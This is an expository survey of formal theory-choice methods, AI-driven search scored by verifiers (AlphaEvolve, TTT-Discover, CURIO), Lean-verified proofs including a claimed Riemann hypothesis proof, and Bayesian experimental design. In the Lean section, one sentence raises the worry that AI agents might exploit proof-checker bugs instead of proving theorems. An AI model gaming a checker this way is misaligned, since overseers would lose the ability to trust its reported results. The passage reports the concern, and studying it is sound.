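$$S_X=9w+4(1-w)=4+5w,\qquad S_Y=7w+8(1-w)=8-w$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X wins 7.5 to 7.3, but with equal weights Y wins 7.5 to 6.5. The totals are equal at $w=2/3$, so two scientists who agree on all four scores will choose different theories if one gives accuracy more than two-thirds of the weight and the other gives it less.

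Weighted sums can also rule out an option that someone might reasonably want. One theory dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The theories that no other theory dominates make up the Pareto front. Three theories with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) are all on the front, because each beats each of the others on one criterion. But no choice of weights selects (4, 4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, its total is always 4, while the larger of the other two totals, $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, is at least 5.

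Multiplying each theory's scores would select the one with a product of 16, since the others' products are zero. Ranking each theory by its worst score would select the same one. A builder therefore has to choose the form of the formula as well as the weights. A sum is the wrong formula for someone who thinks that a theory with no accuracy is worthless, however simple it is.

If one theory is better than all the others on every criterion, it wins however the criteria are weighted. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* argues that this is how scientists with different priorities can come to agree. Its examples include Newton's physics, which it judges superior to Descartes's on every criterion. It accepts that many choices are less clear, including the one between Copernicus and Ptolemy.

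### Arrow's theorem applied to theories

All these sums assume that the scores show how much the theories differ, not just how they rank. If an accuracy score of 9 means only "more accurate than the theory with a 7", it could be replaced with 20. With equal weights, X would then beat Y by 12 to 7.5, although neither theory has changed.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks what scientists could do with rankings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow had studied how to combine voters' rankings of several options into one ranking for society. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as an option, and adapts Arrow's four conditions for a reasonable rule:

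1. **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking however the theories rank on each criterion.
2. **Weak Pareto:** a theory that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two rank on each criterion, and not on any third theory.
4. **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion settles the order of every pair of theories that differ on it.

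Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule can meet all four conditions. Majority voting shows how a rule can fail. Suppose three theories have these rankings:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A might beat theory B on accuracy and scope, while B beats theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each theory then loses to another on two of the three criteria, so majority rule gives no overall ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule for combining the criteria also breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions. Kuhn claimed that there are many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them, but if the theorem applies, none of those ways is acceptable.

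Okasha considers several solutions. Majority voting works when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples, but climate scientists compare many models. Scientists could also let accuracy decide every case and use simplicity only to break ties. This gives up the fourth condition, and it works badly with real data, because a theory that fits every measurement also fits the noise.

The most promising way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that acceptable rules exist if the scores for different voters can be compared. To use this result, scientists must be able to compare a lead in accuracy with a gap in simplicity. A finer scale for each criterion doesn't let them do that, even if it shows that A's lead over B in accuracy is twice B's lead over C. They can make the comparison without a common unit if each criterion has a true zero and no negative scores, because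 they can then compare percentages. Suppose one theory has 10% less scope than another and is 15% more accurate. Multiplying the two ratios gives $0.90\times1.15=1.035$, so a rule that multiplies scores narrowly favours the more accurate theory whatever the units.

Okasha gives two working examples of rules that use comparable numbers. Bayesians rank a theory $T$, given evidence $E$, by the product $P(T)\,P(E\mid T)$, which is how plausible the theory was beforehand times how probable it makes the evidence. In statistics, the Akaike criterion ranks a model by

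$$\log(\text{likelihood})-k$$

where the likelihood measures how well the model fits the data and $k$ is its number of adjustable parameters. A parabola has one more parameter than a straight line, so it wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

Statisticians have arguments for setting the penalty per parameter at exactly that level, because fit and simplicity both help predict new data, and that aim determines how much of one is worth giving up for the other. This supports the objection to calling the criteria "values", at least for simplicity in statistics. It is hard to see what would determine the weight of fruitfulness in the same way. Okasha doubts that scientists can do more than rank theories by fruitfulness, and concludes that escaping Arrow's result probably leads back to Kuhn's, with many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them.

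The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that Arrow's first condition is too strong for theories. A voter could have had different preferences, but if Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been otherwise, so a rule need not cover the case where Ptolemy's is simpler. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted the point but replied that the impossibility might survive on a smaller set of rankings. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Nguyen reported in 2019 that it does not survive under the restriction Morreau had in mind. Arrow's theorem is therefore less of a threat than it first appeared, but the problem of choosing weights remains.

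Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, tries to narrow the choice by having scientists give grades, such as Good or Fair, on one scale for all criteria. Infinitely many rules then meet a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. Adding a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades leaves only one, called Majority Judgment, which ranks theories by their median grade. Boyer-Kassem imagines how an astronomer around 1600 might have graded the two systems:

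| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a median grade of Good, and the tie-break favours Ptolemy because his grades are closer together. Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double, so somebody still has to choose the weights even if only one rule is acceptable.

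### Whose standards decide what is worth pursuing

Scientists also have to judge whether an unfinished idea deserves more work, which philosophers call its pursuitworthiness. Copernicus's theory was worth pursuing long before it was more accurate than Ptolemy's. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, examines AI systems that recommend research directions. Developers often train these systems to predict something observable that is not the same as pursuitworthiness, such as whether two concepts will appear together in a future paper, how often scientists will cite a paper, or how experts will rate an idea.

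A system might predict that researchers will soon test whether material A has property B. The prediction may be correct because two well-connected institutions are likely to work together, or because money is available. If the system then recommends the project, its builders have inferred that the project is good because it is likely, which Khosrowi calls a naturalistic fallacy. Neglect doesn't show that an idea is good either. Some systems look for ideas that scientists would otherwise miss, but scientists may neglect an idea because it is bad.

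Khosrowi sets three requirements for a good recommendation. It must be clear which values the system promotes, the research community must agree that those values and the measures used to represent them are appropriate, and following the recommendation must promote those values. Khosrowi thinks current systems already fail the first requirement. A good record of predictions would not be enough to show that a system's recommendations are good, since once scientists start following its advice, some of its predictions come true because it made them.

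People could choose the values and have the machine optimise for them, but Khosrowi argues that researchers often discover what they value as they go. Machine-learning researchers, for example, recognised many problems of bias and fairness only as their field advanced, and then changed what they studied. The public and its representatives also have a say in which diseases or risks deserve attention. Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the broad directions of research and allocating its resources, even if machines can explore without human input.

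### Science as one objective with several terms

A defender of optimisation could accept all this and still say that science has an objective, only one with many terms. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, writes down a version of it. Let $a_t$ be the next action, such as an experiment or a proof attempt, and let $S_t$ be the current state of the inquiry. In compact notation, the value of the action is

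$$\Phi(a_t,S_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,g_i-\lambda c-\kappa r$$

The gains $g_1$ to $g_5$ are improvements in prediction, knowledge of causes, explanation, novelty and information, while $c$ is the action's cost and $r$ its risk. The coefficients $w_1$ to $w_5$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ weight these terms. The ideal research policy maximises the expected total of $\Phi$ over time, with later steps discounted.

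The formula addresses some of the earlier objections because it rewards explanation as well as prediction and depends on what researchers have learned so far. Publishing a system's coefficients would also partly meet Khosrowi's demand for clear values. Li uses the formula to compare existing systems, and says that specialised models mainly improve prediction while robotic laboratories mainly gain information.

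Li calls the formula schematic and says that each field would have to supply its own account of how actions change the inquiry, what researchers observe, and how they update their beliefs. Setting the coefficients would take more work, because every term needs a unit. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely explanations. Suppose one experiment costs $10,000 and yields 2 bits, while another costs $1,000 and yields half a bit. If nothing else differs, the expensive experiment is better only when a bit is worth more than $6,000. A laboratory could settle on a figure like that, but nobody has a comparable unit for explanation. The terms also overlap. Learning what causes an effect also provides information, so a careless choice of coefficients would count it twice.

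Builders could try to infer the weights from scientists' choices. Anyone who picks X over Y in the earlier example must give accuracy more than two-thirds of the weight, if they are adding the scores. But someone who picks (4, 4) is not following any weighted sum. Different scientists would also imply different weights, and combining them brings back Arrow's problem with people as the voters. Boyer-Kassem shows that combining each scientist's grades into a verdict and then combining the verdicts can give a different result from first combining the scientists' grades on each criterion.

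Some norms may work better as limits than as terms in a sum, because in a sum enough novelty could make up for an exaggerated claim. Li's formula has no term for calibration, which Li mainly treats as a limit on what a system may claim. If a proposed drug works in one laboratory test on cells, the system may report evidence that it works under those conditions, but may not call it a clinically validated therapy.

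Thais and colleagues suggest training models to check their output against a written "constitution" of scientific principles, and rewarding sound reasoning steps as well as correct conclusions. They leave open what a model should do when the principles conflict. A program could also apply the limits, discard every candidate that another one dominates, and show scientists the remaining candidates, which form the Pareto front. The scientists would still have to choose, but they could see what they would give up on the other criteria with each choice.

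## Searching when a program or proof checker supplies the score

Some research problems need no weighing of criteria, because everyone accepts one number as the measure of success and a program can compute it. One example is the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem connected with how often sums of numbers in a set must repeat. Take a function $f$ that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

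$$(f*f)(t)=\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

The aim is to keep the peak of this curve low compared with the area under $f$, which means minimising

$$C(f)=\frac{\max_t\,(f*f)(t)}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

A flat function scores 2. A function with two equally wide steps, one twice as high as the other, scores 16/9, or about 1.78. Nobody knows how low the score can go. Mathematicians have proved that it cannot go below 1.28, and until early 2025 the best known function scored 1.50973. The lowest possible score can be no higher than the score of any known function, so a verifier only has to calculate that function's score.

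### Evolving programs that search

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems where a program can score the answers. It rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* usually used it to evolve programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the best answer it reaches. One slow call to a language model can then start a search that tries millions of candidates with little compute.

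Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes tests on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. For example, it arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. It lowered the record for the autocorrelation problem to 1.5053 and later to 1.50317. Many runs with a small language model beat the old record for a few dollars.

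The results depended on how the researchers wrote the score. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search went faster and further with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch. A distance-based score gives credit for near misses. When the researchers wanted a general formula instead of a single answer, they scored each program on many problem sizes but supplied earlier solutions only for the small ones. Having less data to copy seemed to lead to programs based on more general ideas.

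Hints outside the score also affected the results. One problem asks for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points on a finite grid that almost contain a line through every grid point. On a grid of $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out roughly $q\log q$ points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, it found sets that left out that many, using the same scoring program.

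*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Many of the 67 problems in the mathematics paper came from the literature with a quantity to maximise or minimise already defined, but users without such a quantity have to work out the score as they go.

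### Rewarding the best attempt instead of the average

During an AlphaEvolve search, the language models' prompts change as better programs appear, but their parameters stay fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., January 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model on the single problem being solved.

They begin by defining a discovery. If $R(s)$ is the score of a candidate solution $s$, and $r_{\text{sota}}$ is the best score anyone has achieved, then finding $s$ is a discovery when

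$$R(s)>r_{\text{sota}}$$

and a larger margin makes the discovery more significant. The definition is clear but narrow. With accuracy as the score, Copernicus's astronomy would not have counted as a discovery until Kepler revised it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor fit for this goal because it raises the average reward. Suppose that two policies, meaning two versions of a model that generates attempts, behave as follows. Policy A scores 1 every time. Policy B scores 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 1 for A and 0.2 for B, so training on the average favours A. But if the best known score is 1, policy A will never make a discovery. Twenty-five tries of policy B will produce at least one 2 with probability

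$$1-0.9^{25}\approx0.93$$

With seven or more tries, B's best score is higher than A's on average. AlphaEvolve reports a similar result from comparing language models. Runs that used only an expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

TTT-Discover replaces the expected reward with what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call an entropic objective. For attempts from a given starting point, it is

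$$J_\beta=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number. The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than low ones. For very small $\beta$, ranking policies by $J_\beta$ is the same as ranking them by their average reward. For very large $\beta$, it is the same as ranking them by the highest reward they can reach.

In the example, $J_\beta$ is $\beta$ for policy A and $\log(0.9+0.1e^{2\beta})$ for policy B. Writing $y$ for $e^\beta$, policy B comes out ahead when $0.9+0.1y^2>y$, which rearranges to

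$$(y-1)(y-9)>0$$

Since $\beta$ is positive, $y$ is greater than 1, so B wins once $y$ exceeds 9. That happens when $\beta$ exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2.

The gradient has the same form as the policy gradient for expected reward, except that a weight $w$ takes the place of the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\beta=\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big],\qquad w=\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]}$$

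Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an attempt. For policy B with $\beta=\ln 9$, an attempt that scores 2 has a weight of 9 and one that scores 0 has a weight of 1/9. The average weight is always 1, so the training program subtracts 1 from each weight. Attempts for which the result is positive become more likely, and the others become less likely. A further penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original version.

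### Choosing how strongly to favour the best

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could not find one value of $\beta$ that worked for every task. If $\beta$ is large early in training, a few lucky attempts dominate and training becomes unstable. If it is small later on, when scores are close together, all the weights are close to 1 and the model learns almost nothing. In their example, cutting the record running time for a piece of code from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds might take a breakthrough, but a reward equal to one divided by the running time would rise by only about 5%.

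They therefore let $\beta$ adjust itself. For each group of $N$ attempts from the same starting point, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the program computes each attempt's share of the total weight,

$$q_n=\frac{e^{\beta r_n}}{\sum_{m}e^{\beta r_m}}$$

and looks for the $\beta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}q_n\log(Nq_n)=\ln 2$$

The left side measures how concentrated the weight is. It is zero when every attempt has an equal share, and $\ln 2$ when half the attempts have equal shares and the rest have none. When scores bunch together, reaching the target takes a larger $\beta$, so small improvements still affect the weights noticeably. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the weights, because $\beta$ shrinks to compensate.

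If one attempt in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0, as with policy B, the rule sets $\beta$ at about 1.25 and gives the successful attempts about 58% of the weight. At that value, $J_\beta$ still ranks policy A above policy B. TTT-Discover thus favours the best attempts much more than ordinary training does, but its objective is still far from rewarding only the maximum.

The method also has to choose which earlier solutions to build on. It keeps an archive of up to about 1,000 candidates and picks the ones with the highest value of

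$$Q(s)+c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward among the candidates that the model has produced directly from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the model has not yet built on it. $P(s)$ is larger for candidates that rank higher in the archive. $T$ counts all expansions so far, and $n(s)$ counts those that started from $s$ or its descendants. $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ is the range of rewards in the archive, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The fraction is largest for candidates with the smallest $n(s)$, so the search returns to candidates it has neglected.

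TTT-Discover takes the formula from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, but sets $Q$ to the best result instead of the average. Suppose ten rewrites of a steady program all score 5, while ten rewrites of an erratic program score 9 once and 0 nine times. $Q$ is then 9 for the erratic program and 5 for the steady one, whereas averaging would favour the steady program, 5 to 0.9.

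### What TTT-Discover achieved

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps. They generated 512 attempts at each step, 64 from each of eight starting points, which came to 25,600 attempts and about $500 per problem. For comparison, they drew 25,600 independent samples from the same model without training it.

| Task | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
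|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Code for an Nvidia H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
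| AtCoder geometry contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. AtCoder runs programming contests. The H100 task is to speed up TriMul, an operation that AlphaFold uses.

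TTT-Discover set a record on every task in the table except the second autocorrelation inequality, but some margins were tiny. It beat the best human in the geometry contest by about 0.01%. In another chip-programming competition, none of its programs was faster than the best human entry by a statistically significant amount.

Training did not account for all the progress either. On the minimum overlap problem, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's result by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record. But independent sampling from the untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. Training made a much bigger difference on the H100 task, where the best of 25,600 independent samples took nearly four times as long to run as the best human program.

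Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran versions of the method with parts changed or removed, all on the H100 task:

| Training objective | Choice of starting solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjustable $\beta$ | Full search rule | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Full search rule | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | Full search rule | 1,986 |
| No training | Full search rule | 2,061 |
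| Entropic, adjustable $\beta$ | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions accounts for most of the gain. The entropic objective was barely better than no training at all without this reuse. When earlier solutions were reused, training on the expected reward helped only a little, while the entropic objective with an adjustable $\beta$ beat the human record time of 1,371. Each reported time is the best from one run on a single task, so the exact differences may be partly due to luck.

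The experts who reviewed the results differed in how far they trusted a high score. Davide Torlo, a mathematician, said it was easy to confirm that the functions for the two inequality-type problems gave better bounds. The organisers of the chip competition praised the winning program but noted that it stored numbers at reduced precision, which their rules allowed but which might cause errors in full-scale use. Eric Sun of MIT warned that better scores for removing noise from cell data may not lead to new biological insights. The score in that problem is a proxy for what the researchers want, whereas the scores in the mathematical problems measure it exactly.

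### Adding a reward for curiosity

A method that strongly favours high scores may abandon an approach that starts badly but could have led to better results. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover's training to try to prevent this.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal state changes with each token. CURIO trains a small second network to predict the next internal state from the current one and the token chosen. A large prediction error suggests that the model has moved into unfamiliar territory. The training program compares each error with the average, and uses the result $b_t$ only at tokens where the model departed from its most likely choice. If $A_t$ is the token's ordinary training weight, the new weight is

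$$\tilde A_t=A_t+\eta\,b_t$$

The coefficient $\eta$ starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task, and declines during the run. Setting it to zero makes the method identical to TTT-Discover. The verifier still scores finished solutions, so the bonus changes only what the model learns from its attempts.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 language models with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters, averaging three runs of each. At every size, CURIO did better on five of six mathematical tasks and tied on the sixth, packing circles into a square. Most of the differences were small. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower scores are better, CURIO averaged 1.50315 with the largest model, compared with 1.50376 for the other method. TTT-Discover's score with gpt-oss-120b was better than both, at 1.50287. CURIO's largest gain was 18%, on a task about Hadamard matrices (square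 arrays of 1s and −1s), but the gain on that task was only 3% or 4% with the smaller models.

The comparison somewhat favours CURIO, because Feng and colleagues chose the starting value of $\eta$ for most tasks after trying several values on those tasks. With a larger value, 0.8, some results were worse than with no bonus. They also found that CURIO's programs were more varied, but they measured variety by code length, number of lines and characters used. Two programs can differ in all these ways and still use the same idea. Feng and colleagues say that neither this measure nor the prediction error establishes that the model is exploring new ideas.

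CURIO also doesn't help when every attempt fails. It discards any group of attempts with equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from a group of 64 zeros. TTT-Discover has the same problem, since equal rewards give every attempt a weight of 1, which becomes zero after the subtraction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say TTT-Discover currently works only for problems with continuous scores, and they name pass-or-fail rewards as a main target for future work.

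### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proof is the obvious example of a pass-or-fail reward. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each proof.

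A checker gives more guidance if someone can break a proof into smaller statements. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each step right one time in ten. Attempts at the whole proof will succeed about once in ten billion tries. If the checker can confirm each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a related approach in AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, which generates easier problems when given a hard one and trains on those first. But a person or program has to pick the smaller statements, and the checker's result doesn't show whether proving one of them brings the main theorem any closer.

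In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hales lists the result among theorems with formal proofs.

Two months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this implies the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to the number mathematicians predict. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page note but no paper.

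Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, had listed four tests for AI-written Lean code eight days earlier. On 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all of them:

- **The formal statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
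- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- **The code proves that exact statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers with a formal proof, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people worried AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of proving theorems, though he has not seen an agent try without being asked to.

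Together, these checks settle whether the theorem is true. Hales says that consistency and reliability are what matter to him in mathematics, so for him the checks provide most of what a proof should.

### What a proof checker does not score

A proof checker verifies only the statement it is given, which may not be the one people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said otherwise. The code was correct, but a reader who saw only that it had passed could have wrongly concluded that the checker had verified the paper's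 main theorem.

A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument.

A proof checker also can't be used to determine which statements are worth proving. Before Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had considered it important for more than 160 years, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of it that a machine could check. People had therefore set the goal, and they also had a large part in the search. Torres, citing *Quanta Magazine*, contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated,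 expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check, as the original had. A search rewarded only for passing would have scored the two versions equally. A length penalty would favor the shorter one, but the shortest proof isn't always the easiest to read. Sernau's team also released a "readable edition" about four times as long as the compact one.

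Readability is hard to score, and many mathematicians care about it more than length. According to Torres, Alpöge said written versions of the original proof exceeded 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected the work of extracting the ideas to take years. The mathematician Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof at the least digested end. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the argument with help from AI models. The second draft is 265 pages and still leaves thirteen hypotheses to prove in ordinary mathematical language, although the Lean proof already guarantees the final result.

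This gap matters most to people who want science to provide understanding as well as truth, and it could widen. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal language, but they worry about calls to do it as fast as possible. They say the effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery if done well, but would probably do lasting damage if rushed.

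Search for better constructions produces the same gap on a smaller scale. The best human solution to Erdős's minimum overlap problem was a function with 51 steps. AlphaEvolve found a better-scoring function with 95 steps, and TTT-Discover improved the score again with 600. But simplicity can also help a search. When AlphaEvolve looked for Nikodym sets in three dimensions, the scoring program gave no credit for simplicity, and the first promising construction used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, had trouble analysing them. The researchers simplified the construction by hand, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better bound than AlphaEvolve's.

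## Choosing experiments by the information they are expected to give

A search program can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof because a proof checker can score each one within seconds. A chemist whose experiments each take a week needs some way to compare them before choosing which to run. One long-standing approach is to pick the experiment expected to give the most information. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure this, and applied the measure to problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

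Statisticians call the resulting method Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write $\theta$ for what the experimenter wants to learn, $\xi$ for the design of the experiment and $y$ for its outcome. The method uses these probabilities:

- **Prior**, $p(\theta)$: how probable each possibility is before the experiment.
- **Likelihood**, $p(y\mid\theta,\xi)$: how probable each outcome would be if a given possibility were true.
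- **Posterior**, $p(\theta\mid y,\xi)$: how probable each possibility is after the outcome. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Entropy, $H[p]=-\sum p\log_2 p$, measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and zero for a certainty. An outcome's information gain is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the method averages over the possible outcomes to get the expected information gain:

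$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\Big[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\Big]$$

Suppose a chemist has two explanations for why the battery electrolyte conducts well in simulation but badly in the laboratory, and thinks them equally likely. Either resistance at the grain boundaries is slowing the lithium ions, or the sample contains an impurity. Heating the sample makes its grains grow, which will raise the conductivity with probability 0.9 if the grain boundaries are to blame and 0.1 if an impurity is.

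The uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If the conductivity rises, Bayes' rule gives the grain-boundary explanation a probability of 0.9, and the uncertainty falls to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.47$$

If it does not rise, the impurity gets the 0.9 and the uncertainty is again 0.47. The expected gain is therefore about 0.53 bits.

The chemist could instead mix in an additive that has a 0.9 probability of raising the conductivity whichever explanation is right. Either outcome would leave the explanations equally likely, so the expected information gain is zero. The additive might produce a much better battery, but the formula does not include that benefit.

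Experimenters usually apply the method in rounds, using each posterior as the next prior. After one heating test, one explanation has a probability of 0.9, so a second test has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. A single result can have a negative gain, meaning that it increases uncertainty. If the second test contradicted the first, the explanations would be equally likely again and the uncertainty would return to 1 bit. The average gain over all possible outcomes is never negative. It equals the expected Bayesian surprise, where surprise is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after a result.

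### Searching for the best design instead

A chemist who only wanted a better electrolyte would try the additive. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search for better designs. As Yu and colleagues explain in their tutorial, it uses a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to predict how each untested design will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is high where data are scarce. An acquisition function scores each design from its prediction, and the program tests the one with the highest score.

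One widely used acquisition function is expected improvement. If $f^*$ is the best result so far, a design $x$ scores

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f(x)-f^*)\big]$$

A result below the record counts as zero, however bad it is. When the surrogate's prediction is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma}$$

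where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. Suppose the record is 10. Design A has a predicted value of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and design B has a predicted value of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. Their scores are 0.54 and 0.76. The program tests B, which has only a 37% chance of beating the record but could beat it by a lot. If B's standard deviation were 0.5, its score would be 0.004.

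The acquisition function does not account for whether anyone could make the design, so AntBO, the antibody program, searches only sequences similar to antibodies that people already know how to develop.

The two methods overlap. Rainforth and colleagues point out that $\theta$ can be almost anything, including the location of a function's highest point, and in that case information gain becomes a rule for optimisation. The difference lies in what a campaign has to deliver at the end. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, which contrasts improving a property with testing explanations, gives each aim its own final loss:

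| Aim of the campaign | What it delivers | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a property | A recommended design | How far it falls short of the best feasible design |
| Test explanations | A decision that depends on which explanation is right | The expected cost of deciding wrongly |
| Map a response | A model that predicts outcomes | Its average error over a range of conditions fixed in advance |

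Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another. A program can find an excellent electrolyte without learning why it conducts, or predict the conductivity of most mixtures well but miss the best one. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends measuring the best-performing design again independently, since noise may have made it look better than it is.

### Information about what?

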